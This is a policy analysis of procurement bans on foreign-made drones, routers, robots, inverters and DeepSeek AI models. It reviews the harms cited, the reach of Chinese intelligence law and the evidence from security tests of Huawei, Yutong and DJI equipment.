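# Procurement rules for foreign-made AI models, robots and accelerators: lessons from the bans on foreign drones and telecom equipment

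## What has been restricted, and how the rules spread from telecom to AI

Since 2017 a number of governments, led by the United States, have restricted commercial technology from foreign suppliers, most of them Chinese. The restrictions began with drones, mobile-network equipment and security cameras, and by 2026 had extended to home routers, walking robots and an AI company's models. Some rules bind only an army or a ministry, others bind the companies that sell to the state, and the latest American ones keep new products from every buyer in the country. The worry is much the same each time. The products run software, connect to a network and often stay in contact with their maker, so a government that can give the maker orders might use them to spy, cause damage or apply pressure. The worry is greatest for sensitive institutions, meaning public bodies and operators whose data or continued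 working matters to national security or public safety, such as ministries, police forces, hospitals, laboratories and utilities.

### What the maker can still reach after the sale

Much of the argument concerns the update channel, the route by which a maker can change a product's software after sale. A drone or router typically contacts the maker's server, downloads a new version and installs it after checking the maker's digital signature. Owners want these updates because they repair security flaws. But whoever controls the signature can also insert a backdoor (a hidden way to gain access to the product or change its behaviour), switch the product off, or stop sending repairs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before anyone may sell them in the United States, published a warning from US security agencies that foreign drones could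 be "disabled at will via software updates" (*Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) and UAS Critical Components Produced Abroad*, 2025).

AI models reach users in two forms, which differ in how much access the developer keeps to the user's data and the model. A hosted service runs on the provider's servers, so the provider receives whatever the user types and can alter the model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The model itself then sends nothing to the developer, and it does not change until the user installs another version. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, offers its models both ways. A ban on "DeepSeek" covers both unless the drafter separates them, even though a clerk who pastes a draft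 into DeepSeek's own app sends it to the company and a hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own server does not.

Either way, the model runs on accelerators. These are chips, such as graphics processors, that do most of the computing for training and running AI because they can perform many calculations at once. Accelerators also depend on software that their makers update.

### What counts as foreign-origin

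A foreign-origin product, in the broad sense, is one made abroad or by a company that a foreign state owns, controls or can compel. Rules differ on which of these counts, and the difference matters.

A home router could be Vietnamese by place of manufacture, American by ownership, Chinese by legal jurisdiction and Taiwanese by its most important component. This would be true if a contract manufacturer assembled it in Vietnam, shareholders in California owned the brand, the engineers who write and sign its software worked in Shenzhen, where the Chinese state can order them to cooperate, and its main chip came from Taiwan. The example is invented but realistic. According to ModemGuides' *FCC Bans All New Foreign-Made Routers*, a vendor's blog post, TP-Link builds its hardware in Vietnam, while Netgear, an American company, relies on contract manufacturers in Taiwan and Southeast Asia.

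Unlike a law that lists companies, the American router rule of March 2026 can block a foreign-produced router even if its brand is not on a list. The FCC (2026) adopted a definition of production that includes manufacturing, assembly, design and development, whatever the producer's nationality. *Firewall Up*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that a router designed in the United States and assembled elsewhere is foreign. A router designed abroad and built in the United States seems to be foreign too, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer Routers to Banned Equipment List* (2026).

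Robots and power inverters (the devices that convert current from solar panels and batteries for the grid) face a different test. According to Thompson Hine (2026), a product is foreign if it fails to qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American purchasing rules. The law firm Steptoe, describing the same standard for drones, says the product must be manufactured in the United States and domestic components must make up more than 65 per cent of the cost. Ownership and design are not part of the test. A robot built in Ohio from mostly American parts would therefore count as domestic even if it were designed in Shenzhen and the engineers who signed its updates, the people best placed to misuse it, were still there.

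US officials treat ownership, place of manufacture and control of software as separate questions when they consider exemptions. A router maker that wants an exemption must disclose every owner with five per cent or more, the nationality of its directors, its place of incorporation, the origin of each component, the site of final assembly and the entity responsible for software updates. Someone drafting a procurement rule can start from the same list and choose the items relevant to the harm the rule is meant to prevent before writing a definition.

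### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

Several later American measures rely on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment judged an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get the authorization they need to be sold.

| Date | Measure | Whose products | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | US Army orders its units to stop using DJI drones | One Chinese company | Army units |
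| September 2017 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) orders the removal of Kaspersky antivirus software | One Russian company | Federal civilian agencies |
| August 2018 | Congress bars Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, and Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera surveillance and radio equipment, from federal purchasing | Five Chinese companies | Federal agencies from August 2019; contractors and grant recipients from August 2020 |
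| November 2019 | FCC votes to stop carriers from spending its subsidies on Huawei and ZTE | Two Chinese companies | Subsidized carriers |
| December 2019 | Congress bars the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones | One country | The US military |
| July 2020 | UK government tells mobile operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and remove it by the end of 2027 | One Chinese company | UK mobile operators |
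| March 2021 | FCC publishes its first Covered List | The five companies of 2018 | Subsidized carriers; after a rule change in November 2022, sellers of new models too |
| December 2022 | Congress widens the Pentagon's drone ban | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The US military and its contractors |
| December 2023 | Congress passes the American Security Drone Act | Mainly companies based in China or under its control | All federal agencies; users of federal grants from December 2025 |
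| December 2024 | Congress orders a security review of the drone makers DJI and Autel within a year | Two Chinese companies | Security agencies, which must decide |
| 22 December 2025 | FCC adds foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List | Every foreign country | Anyone selling a new model in the US |
| 23 March 2026 | FCC adds consumer routers | Every foreign country | As above |
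| 28 July 2026 | FCC adds humanoid and four-legged robots, and power inverters | Every foreign country | As above |
| 20 October 2026 | DHS publishes an order, dated 24 July, to remove DeepSeek products | One Chinese company | Federal civilian agencies |

### From named companies to every foreign maker

In the early measures, officials named a particular supplier, such as Kaspersky or Huawei, and gave reasons specific to that company. The drone laws target countries instead. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* (Inman, Roberson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Congress extended its 2019 ban to defence contractors flying drones from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and barred the Coast Guard from operating Chinese drones. Under such a rule, a maker's own record no longer matters, because the objection is to the government with authority over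 it.

In December 2025 the executive branch also stopped singling out particular countries. Congress had asked only for a decision on named companies, as Inman and colleagues point out, but the agencies listed every drone made outside the United States. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) describes such equipment as identified "by place of production, not by entity", so allies' products are covered along with China's. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says the prohibition applies on its face to all foreign countries but is widely understood to be aimed at China. That aim is clear for robots, since China has roughly 85 per cent of the humanoid market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*.

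Part of the justification changed too. The risk that a hostile state might compel a manufacturer is a poor reason to keep out a drone built in Norway, but the agencies also objected to dependence on any foreign factory. In the drone determination, they argued that drones and their main parts must be made in the United States so that industry could meet wartime demand. Applicants for a router exemption must accordingly submit a dated plan for moving manufacture to the United States. Under the older lists, the government had to find fault with a company before restricting its products, whereas a foreign drone maker must now persuade the Pentagon or DHS to clear its products. By 18 March 2026, four drone-related products had been cleared, including one from ScoutDI of Norway and a group from Mobilicom of Israel.

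Category rules are also harder to target precisely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the inverter entry of 28 July was broad enough to cover a good deal of harmless power equipment. On 20 August the FCC (2026) narrowed it to inverters that work with the utility grid and can communicate remotely. The drone listing threatened to block security updates for drones that Americans already owned, because even a minor change to a listed device can require a new authorization, which a listed device cannot get. FCC engineers had to waive the rule until at least 1 January 2029.

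The restrictions are still expanding. Only the drone entry on the FCC's Covered List covers components, but in July 2026 the agency announced plans to cover the parts inside other listed products, as Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* reported. The FCC has also proposed to stop imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved. The law firm Pillsbury contrasts this with the robot and inverter listing, which left earlier approvals in place.

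AI models have not followed this path. The Covered List of 28 July 2026 has no entry for them or for accelerators. Governments began to restrict DeepSeek early in 2025. In February, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on government computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and several American states acted at about the same time. One state order described by Inside Global Tech (2025) applied to state employees, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network. The 2026 federal order is of the oldest type, which targets one named company and applies to a set of government buyers. It rests on a 2018 supply-chain law that grew out of the Kaspersky directive, according to a note on Mondaq. It reaches further down the supply chain than the 2017 measures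 did, because it extends to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

### Who has to comply, and who is left out

The Covered List restricts anyone who wants to bring a new model to market, but it does not affect devices that people already own or models approved earlier. A police force could keep using a Chinese robot dog it bought in 2025, and could buy another of the same approved model, unless a separate purchasing rule prevented it. The FCC's (2026) fact sheet on robots adds that the listing does not affect sales to federal agencies or their use of the devices. The DeepSeek order, by contrast, requires civilian agencies to remove the products, except from their national security systems, but leaves private companies and individuals free to use them.

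Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, is the most visible defender of the expanding restrictions. He welcomed the robot listing as a way to "secure America's critical supply chains", and *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that he stood by the policy. The security agencies behind the listings argue that waiting for proof of sabotage means acting too late, and that a country unable to make its own routers or drones is vulnerable no matter who makes them. The Chinese government and DJI oppose the restrictions. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* records the government's reaction to the DeepSeek order, and DJI spent 2025 asking US agencies to carry out the review that Congress had ordered. Buyers also complain that no major consumer router brand manufactures at any real scale in the United States. The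 dispute is over whether place of manufacture is a good proxy for risk, as the router case shows. The agencies cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state, as evidence against foreign-made routers. But when the US Justice Department broke up a network of routers the group had hijacked, in December 2023, most were old models from the American brands Cisco and Netgear, which the hackers had compromised without a manufacturer's help after security updates ended.

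## Stating the harm: spying, sabotage and dependence, and the cases on record

A ban on foreign-made routers guards against manufacturers that misuse their access after the sale, but Volt Typhoon did not get in that way. Because a strict rule can miss the harm it was meant to prevent, drafters should state that harm first. Officials sometimes group several harms together. TechSpot's *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* (2026) lists the data robots gather, the possibility of remote control, and dependence on foreign supply chains among the official reasons for the July 2026 restrictions on robots and inverters. A ban addresses most of these concerns at once but is the most expensive option, and a buyer who knows which harm matters can often use a less restrictive measure.

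### Four harms and what closes each

Suppose a hospital buys a foreign-made robot that carries medicines between wards. It has cameras, a map of the building, a wireless connection and an update channel.

The robot could pass data to a foreign state. Its cameras record the wards, its software sends some of the recordings to the maker's servers for storage or fault-finding, and the state then demands a copy from the maker. The hospital can prevent this by running the robot from a local server and using its firewall to block every outside connection the robot attempts, so that the data stays in the building. Some drones have offline modes for the same purpose, though only testing can show whether they work. Storing the data in a friendly country is a weaker fix, because staff at the maker's headquarters may still be able to log in. A hosted AI service cannot work offline, because it runs on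 the provider's servers.

Someone at the maker could also stop the robot or change what it does by sending a signed update, which security software would be unlikely to block. The hospital therefore needs to control when updates are installed. It blocks automatic updates, tries each new version on one spare robot, and releases it to the others some days later. That should catch crude sabotage, but it would probably miss code written to wait for a certain date, and the delay leaves known security flaws unfixed. For equipment that can hurt people when it fails, a manual override is more important than any filter.

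If the robot is on the hospital's ordinary network, an intruder can also use it to attack other machines, such as the server that holds patient records. The intruder could be the maker or anyone else who finds an unrepaired flaw, and researchers have found serious flaws in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The usual defense, which American robots need too, is segmentation. The hospital puts the robot on its own network, where it can reach only its control server, and logs whatever it tries to contact.

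A buyer can lose supplies or updates without any intrusion, so firewalls don't prevent this harm. If a foreign government forbids exports or the maker drops the product, a hospital can run out of batteries and security patches. China did something like this in 2024, when its sanctions cut the American drone maker Skydio off from a battery supplier. Spare parts, a second supplier and a contract that releases the source code if support ends all reduce the risk. Domestic production also helps if there is time to build it.

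These remedies conflict. A robot with no internet connection is safe from hostile updates, but it also misses useful ones. A ban can cause the loss of updates it was meant to prevent, as the FCC's drone listing nearly did.

### Whether a Chinese company could refuse its government

A maker's honesty offers little protection against leaked data or sabotage if its government can give it orders. Western governments usually cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017. It requires all organizations and citizens to "provide support and assistance to and cooperate with the State intelligence work", and to keep secret what they know of that work, so a customer could not expect to hear about a request.

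The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), concluded that the law applies to every company established in China, whoever owns it, and could apply to a Chinese group's subsidiaries abroad. The firm noted that the law has no territorial limit, although China's Cyber Security Law does. It added that a parent company in China can instruct a foreign subsidiary or replace its managers, and that Chinese citizens on the subsidiary's staff may fall under the law wherever they live. A foreign parent company does not come under the law merely because it owns a Chinese subsidiary.

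The law would therefore cover an American router brand's engineers in Shenzhen. NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese security laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms to assist. However, Mannheimer Swartling relied on a literal reading of an English translation and did not address what the law requires of those it covers.

Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun on whether Chinese law could compel it to help with spying, and gave it to the FCC in May 2018. The opinion mainly argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, that the law protects companies' legitimate interests, and that it does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries outside China. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these claims to other lawyers. Lester Ross, a partner at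 WilmerHale in Beijing, called the backdoor argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the general duty to co-operate. Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm said that Huawei could not refuse. Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong thought the territorial limit irrelevant, since the state can punish a refusal whatever the law says. Huawei also told the British parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed the opinion. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, a critique of Huawei's campaign in central Europe, that review came with an explicit disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

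Scholars also disagree about what China's National Intelligence Law requires. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) saw a shift from defence to offence and described the new duties as ill-defined and open-ended. Jeremy Daum, who runs a project that translates Chinese statutes, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to require active help with gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, the law's penalties apply only to people who obstruct intelligence work, and companies must co-operate only "in accordance with law". Daum still thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

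The wording of Article 7 of China's intelligence law may not matter much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, argues that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies find it hard to refuse to cooperate because of where power lies in China, not because of any statute. If so, repealing Article 7 would change little. A ministry that bases its rule on the article's text is relying on the most disputable part of its case.

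Huawei also replied that every government does this. At a 2019 trade fair, its chairman, Guo Ping, told the audience to ask Edward Snowden about Prism, the US surveillance programme Snowden had exposed (Fortune, 2019). The comparison has some merit. Yang recounts how Microsoft won an appeal against the US Justice Department, which wanted data the company held in Dublin, and how the United States then passed a law that forces companies to hand over data stored overseas.

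American and Chinese companies differ in what they can do about a government order. Microsoft could fight in court and win, at least until Congress changed the law, whereas Yang found no public example of a company that had refused such a request from Beijing except by leaving the country. The difference is real but one of degree, and Chinese officials now make the same kind of accusation against the American chip maker Nvidia. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia could apply the compulsion argument to suppliers from both countries. It would then have to judge which government is more likely to use this power against it, and a rule should state that political judgement openly instead of presenting it as a finding about a product.

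### The public cases, from the firmest evidence to the weakest

The existence of a power to compel does not show that anyone has used it. Four cases recur in this debate, and press reports often confuse things that a drafter needs to distinguish. A flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider in, whereas a backdoor is put there on purpose, though the two can look identical in the code. A capability, such as remote access to a vehicle's battery, is also different from its use. Testers can establish a capability by taking the product apart, but proving intent or use requires documents, network logs or witnesses.

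Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, produced the firmest evidence, though only of what a maker could do. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes tests on a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The buses ran in underground mines to block outside signals (Fortune, 2025). Their cameras had no internet connection, so they posed no risk of sending pictures out. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, and its maker had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or put it out of service, but did not report that anyone had tried.

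Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it stored European data in Frankfurt, and that updates needed the operator's approval and affected only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong and Ruter disagree about whether the channel reaches the power system, which an engineer can check. Ruter's account deserves more weight because Ruter had examined the bus itself.

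The test is a poor comparison between countries because Ruter set a new Chinese bus against an older Dutch one, and the difference may be due to age. Ruter's remedies did not depend on origin either. Because the Yutong bus had a single route to the outside world, Ruter could isolate it easily, and could also delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they arrived. It announced firewalls and stricter security requirements for future purchases, but did not announce that it would withdraw the buses. It also warned that later models, with more closely linked systems, will be harder to secure, so the easy remedy may not last. The experts also found vulnerabilities, since repaired, in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, which shows that a third party can get into a maker's update channel.

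The account of Vodafone's dispute with Huawei over Italian home routers comes from internal documents, and both companies accept part of it. Bloomberg's report of April 2019, which TechCentral carried in full, quotes a Vodafone presentation from October 2009 that listed 26 open bugs in the routers, six of them critical. In January 2011 Vodafone Italy began a deeper inquiry. An independent contractor found that the routers had a telnet service, an old way to control a device remotely by typing commands, which Vodafone did not allow. Vodafone asked Huawei to remove it, and Huawei gave an assurance that the problem was fixed, but further tests showed that the service could still start. Huawei then refused to remove it completely, because it needed telnet to configure and test the routers, and offered to disable it afterwards. Vodafone's security chief, Bryan Littlefair, complained of Huawei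 "agreeing to remove the code, then trying to hide it".

Vodafone publicly took a milder line, telling reporters that Huawei had fixed the problems in 2011 and 2012, that it had no evidence of any compromised data, and that the supposed backdoor was a commonly used diagnostic protocol. Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012* reports that Huawei denied concealing backdoors. People involved in the discussions told Bloomberg that the weaknesses lasted beyond 2012 and also existed in Vodafone's networks in four other countries.

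The access certainly existed, but whether it was a backdoor depends on a motive that the documents do not settle. Stefano Zanero, who teaches computer security at Politecnico di Milano, said in the same report that most backdoors would be designed to look like mistakes, and that these weaknesses had "all the characteristics", including a tendency to come back in later versions. But a maker that wanted telnet for its own factory tests could have behaved in the same way. ITPro's *Huawei security issue far less threatening than first thought* (2019) points out that even the largest makers ship devices with insecure remote access. A procurement rule can avoid the question of motive by forbidding any remote access that the supplier has not documented and the buyer cannot switch off. It can also require the buyer to test again after each promised repair, since it was Vodafone's second test that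 exposed the problem.

In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that servers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which the Chinese government had built and paid for, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Technical staff had noticed in January 2017 that traffic peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty, according to Africanews (2018). DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) notes that the Chinese ambassador denied the report and that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. Other outlets, including the *Financial Times*, later confirmed the theft. The African Union bought its own servers and turned down China's offer to configure them.

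The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2018* (2018) added that Huawei had supplied the computing and storage in the building's data centre. The article does not accuse the company of complicity and names other possible explanations, such as an insider or incompetence, but it asks how Huawei could have missed a nightly transfer for five years. Huawei answered that the African Union's own staff ran the equipment, that the company had no access to the data, and that Moussa Faki, chairman of the African Union Commission, had denied any theft. The union later extended its partnership with the company, according to the headline of *African Union Renews Huawei Alliance After Allegations of Spying*.

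Accounts from several newspapers' sources and the replacement of the servers make a data theft fairly likely. How the data left is much less certain, and without public network logs, outsiders can't tell whether the supplier's equipment played any part. The case is also far from an ordinary purchase, because a foreign government put up the whole building and a company from the same country fitted out its data centre.

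The inverter reports have the gravest implications but the weakest evidence. In May 2025 Reuters reported (in a story reprinted by The Watch, a magazine for American military readers) that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries, including cellular radios in some of the batteries. The story relies on two anonymous sources, who did not name any manufacturer or say how many devices they had found. The Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discovery. It said that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that such a function "may not have malicious intent". pv magazine (2025) could not verify the report, and the security specialist Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo". DW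 knows of no case in which anyone used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

The report matters because the possible damage is large. Experts told Reuters that control of three or four gigawatts could disrupt European electricity supplies, and an association of European solar manufacturers, which has a commercial interest, estimates that more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity depend on Chinese-made inverters. A utility can take precautions even if it doubts the report. Its firewall would not stop a hidden radio, because the radio's signal never passes through the utility's network, but it can open up a sample of the delivered units and require, by contract, a full list of components and functions.

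### Salt Typhoon and bans by origin

The Salt Typhoon hackers, whom Western governments tie to the Chinese state, broke into American telecom companies' networks without needing Chinese-made equipment. In August 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from allied countries described the method in a joint advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), published by the FBI's reporting centre IC3. The hackers concentrated on the large backbone routers of major telecom providers, according to National Law Review's *CISA Issues Advisory on Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They entered through known vulnerabilities, altered the routers to keep their access, and used trusted connections to move into other networks. Most of the equipment with those vulnerabilities came from American makers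 such as Cisco.

The FBI counted more than 200 American companies targeted by the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). The victims included AT&T and Verizon, and the hackers sought phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Chinese companies took part as contractors to the attackers. The NSA linked the activity to three firms that provide cyber services to China's Ministry of State Security and its army.

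These intruders would still have got in if American carriers had removed every Chinese-made part from their networks, because equipment with unrepaired flaws provides a foothold wherever it was made. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned four years earlier that weaknesses in national telecom networks had created a "perilous" situation. That was about the time the FCC stopped authorizing new Huawei and ZTE models. T-Mobile escaped the worst because its staff went looking for intruders. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system by hand. Such groups also keep trying after a defeat. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon built a new network after the American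 authorities had moved against it.

Some critics argue that the maker's nationality hardly matters. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, wrote during the dispute over Huawei's 5G equipment that no known case of Chinese cyber espionage in the previous ten years had relied on the target's use of Huawei products. Security experts in the Christian Science Monitor's *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say* said that state hackers show no preference for one manufacturer's technology. American officials offered little evidence to the contrary. The 2012 congressional investigation found a potential for harm but no actual breach, and in 2019 a National Security Agency official said that no "smoking gun" on Huawei was coming, according to CyberScoop's *No 'smoking gun' evidence coming on Huawei, NSA official says*.

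This is good evidence that a ban will not end hacking, but weaker evidence that Chinese equipment is safe. The big American carriers had bought little from Huawei, so their experience cannot show what Huawei equipment would have done in their networks. Access through a maker's own update channel would also leave fewer traces than a break-in, because a signed update looks like routine maintenance. And a state may prefer to save such access for a war, when switching off a grid or a phone network would be worth more than the phone records of officials. If so, the absence of past cases is weaker evidence about sabotage than about spying. But no record of good behaviour could count against this argument, so it needs a limit. The obvious one is to apply it only where a sudden failure would do grave damage.

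Chinese equipment and Chinese hacking are also harder to separate than the critics suggest. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House investigation reached two findings in August 2026. Three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite federal crackdowns, and one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) replied that such claims ignore how global communications work. They have a point, since internet traffic crosses many companies' networks and a carrier on the route may know nothing about what it carries. But the investigation also found that American measures had left the carriers' equipment and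 links in place, where a hostile state could still use them.

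## Testing the product: what security assessments of DJI drones found and missed

Chinese drones are better documented than Chinese routers, buses and inverters, which the public knows about mostly from single incidents. Between 2017 and 2026, government agencies, security firms and university researchers repeatedly examined the products of DJI, the Shenzhen company that dominates the market for small drones. None of the tests found DJI passing a customer's pictures to the Chinese government, but several found weaknesses that a hostile manufacturer or an outsider could have used. These results can help anyone who plans to test a foreign product before restricting it judge how far to trust a clean result.

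### Warnings without a test, 2017

The best-known accusation against DJI came from investigators in the Los Angeles office of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who did not examine a drone. In the bulletin *Da Jiang Innovations (DJI) Likely Providing U.S. Critical Infrastructure and Law Enforcement* (9 August 2017), they judged "with moderate confidence" that the company was giving American infrastructure and police data to the Chinese government. They relied on press reports and one source in the drone industry. The source said DJI's apps uploaded users' information to cloud storage in Taiwan, China and Hong Kong, where the Chinese government probably had access to it. The source also linked a Californian wine producer's purchase of DJI drones to Chinese companies' later purchases of nearby vineyards, but the only evidence for this link was the order of events.

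DJI (2017) replied through its law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, that the claims were false and that the source might be a competitor. It singled out claims that anyone could check, such as the one that its apps registered facial-recognition data even when switched off. The bulletin's best-supported item, taken from the *New York Times*, was a 2016 statement by a DJI spokesperson that the company complied with Chinese government requests for data collected in China. That is little evidence of what happens to data from an American utility's flights.

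A US Navy office warned in May 2017 that DJI's system was "highly vulnerable" because outsiders could watch its video or take control of the aircraft. The office also admitted that the Pentagon had "minimal technical information" about such drones and that no thorough study existed, as Vavra (2019) reported from the document. The Army's August 2017 order to stop using DJI drones cited a Navy memo from May, apparently this one.

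### Traffic tests and the Government Edition, 2018 to 2020

DJI's lawyers hired the consultancy Kivu in October 2017. Kivu bought four consumer models at retail (the Spark, Mavic Pro, Phantom 4 Pro and Inspire 2) and tested them in the United States with version 4.1.22 of DJI's GO 4 phone app. DJI gave it access to engineers and source code. Kivu concluded that users controlled what the drones collected and sent. Photos, videos and flight logs left the phone only when the user chose to upload them, and then went to servers in the United States.

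DroneDJ's *Kivu's report on DJI's UAV Data Transmission and Storage practices* shows that Kivu also found data going to China. The app sent diagnostic reports to two servers in Shenzhen and Beijing run by the Chinese company Tencent. The diagnostic database held the phone's hardware identifier, its last internet address and the latitude and longitude of the flight area. A user could prevent this by changing a setting or disconnecting the phone, but a utility that kept the defaults could have revealed where it was flying. DJI's website summarizes the study only as concluding that DJI is "capable of protecting users' personal data". *A DJI Bug Exposed Drone Photos and User Data* (Dissent, 2018) describes a flaw in DJI's cloud service, made public nine months after Kivu finished, that could have let an attacker take over accounts and see users' photos and videos.

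The Interior Department, which uses drones to map wildfires and watch volcanoes, rejected DJI's ordinary products in 2015. It then worked with the company on a locked-down "Government Edition" of the Matrice 600 Pro and the Mavic Pro. Over 15 months it flew the Matrice 1,133 times and the Mavic 1,112 times, mostly to test how well they did the department's work. NASA, a contractor and another federal agency with its national laboratory tested data security and confirmed that the special software was secure.

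The Department of the Interior's *Key Messages and FAQ's* (2019) authorized only particular versions of the software, and only for missions whose data the department could publish anyway. Staff could not install an update without a new outside test and written permission. The department called the arrangement an interim solution because testing every update took too much time and money.

In October 2019 the Idaho National Laboratory reported on four Department of the Interior drones, including the two DJI models, in work commissioned by CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS. According to Defense Daily, the laboratory saw no data leak, but it called its work a "limited-scope analysis" and warned that a leak could still happen in the right circumstances. It had not been able to examine the hardware, firmware and radio signals in more depth. The Department of the Interior (2021) later told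 the White House that it had asked the Pentagon to join the department's own tests and that the Pentagon had declined, citing other priorities. The interior secretary grounded the whole fleet on 30 October 2019.

In 2020, the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested the two Government Edition models and the Mavic 2 Enterprise for PrecisionHawk, an American drone company that used DJI aircraft. It found no connections to DJI or to Chinese servers. Nearly all the weaknesses Booz Allen listed required an attacker to hold the drone or be within radio range, according to PrecisionHawk's statement in DroneXL (2020).

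The exceptions were more serious. A Government Edition drone could reach commercial servers and download ordinary firmware over the internet, which defeated the purpose of having a separate edition. sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a sceptical reading of the published reports, says the testers stopped counting this as a vulnerability after software updates in February 2020 but never re-examined other findings, such as weak encryption on the radio link. Fixing flaws during a test is normal and useful, but a buyer who reads only the summary will not learn that the Government Edition's update route had been open.

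### The app, the radio link and an unwelcome Pentagon report

In July 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv analysed the code of DJI's GO 4 app for Android phones and found two features that contacted a server and waited for an instruction to install an update or a new program. One was DJI's own and the other was part of a component from Weibo, the Chinese social network. Both could bypass Google's app store, and the app had access to the phone's contacts, microphone, camera and location. The app also used techniques common in malware to make analysis difficult. GRIMM, an American firm, confirmed the main findings and said that an unnamed vendor of defence and public-safety technology had asked for the research.

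Neither firm showed that anyone had used the features to harm a customer. DJI argued that forced updates stopped people from flying with hacked apps that removed safety limits, and it complained of "inaccuracies and misleading statements". DroneXL's *DJI updates DJI Go and DJI Go 4 app* (2020) reports that DJI then issued new versions of its apps with a note about crashes and stability, and that the public relations agency of Parrot, a French rival, circulated a second Synacktiv report on another DJI app. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) found that versions of GO 4 from DJI's own update service asked for more permissions than the one in Google's store, so two people using GO 4 could be running different software.

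FTI Consulting reviewed DJI's products for the company in 2020, when it read the apps' source code and examined the devices, and in 2024, when it tested the Mavic 3T drone with the Pilot 2 app and RC Pro controller. Both reviews supported DJI's claims about Local Data Mode, a setting meant to keep the app from sending data over the internet. FTI also reported that data shared with DJI stayed in the United States, but that finding covered only "first-party data transmissions". sUAS News points out that some connections to other companies' servers ended in Germany and Ireland.

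A Pentagon report that became public in 2021 found no malicious code in the two Government Edition models and recommended them for government use. In July the Pentagon called the report inaccurate, said its release was unauthorized, and repeated that DJI's systems posed potential threats to national security. It did not publish a test with a different result. A procurement officer could only conclude that the Pentagon's position did not depend on the results of such tests.

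University researchers tested the drones themselves. Many DJI models broadcast a signal called DroneID, which gives the position of the aircraft and its operator so that police can find them. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (Bender, 2022) showed that inexpensive radio equipment could read this signal, which DJI had described as encrypted. Schiller and colleagues confirmed this in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023) and also sent malformed commands to the firmware of several consumer models. They found 16 vulnerabilities. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the operator's phone, in some cases crashing the drone in flight. DJI fixed the flaws before publication.

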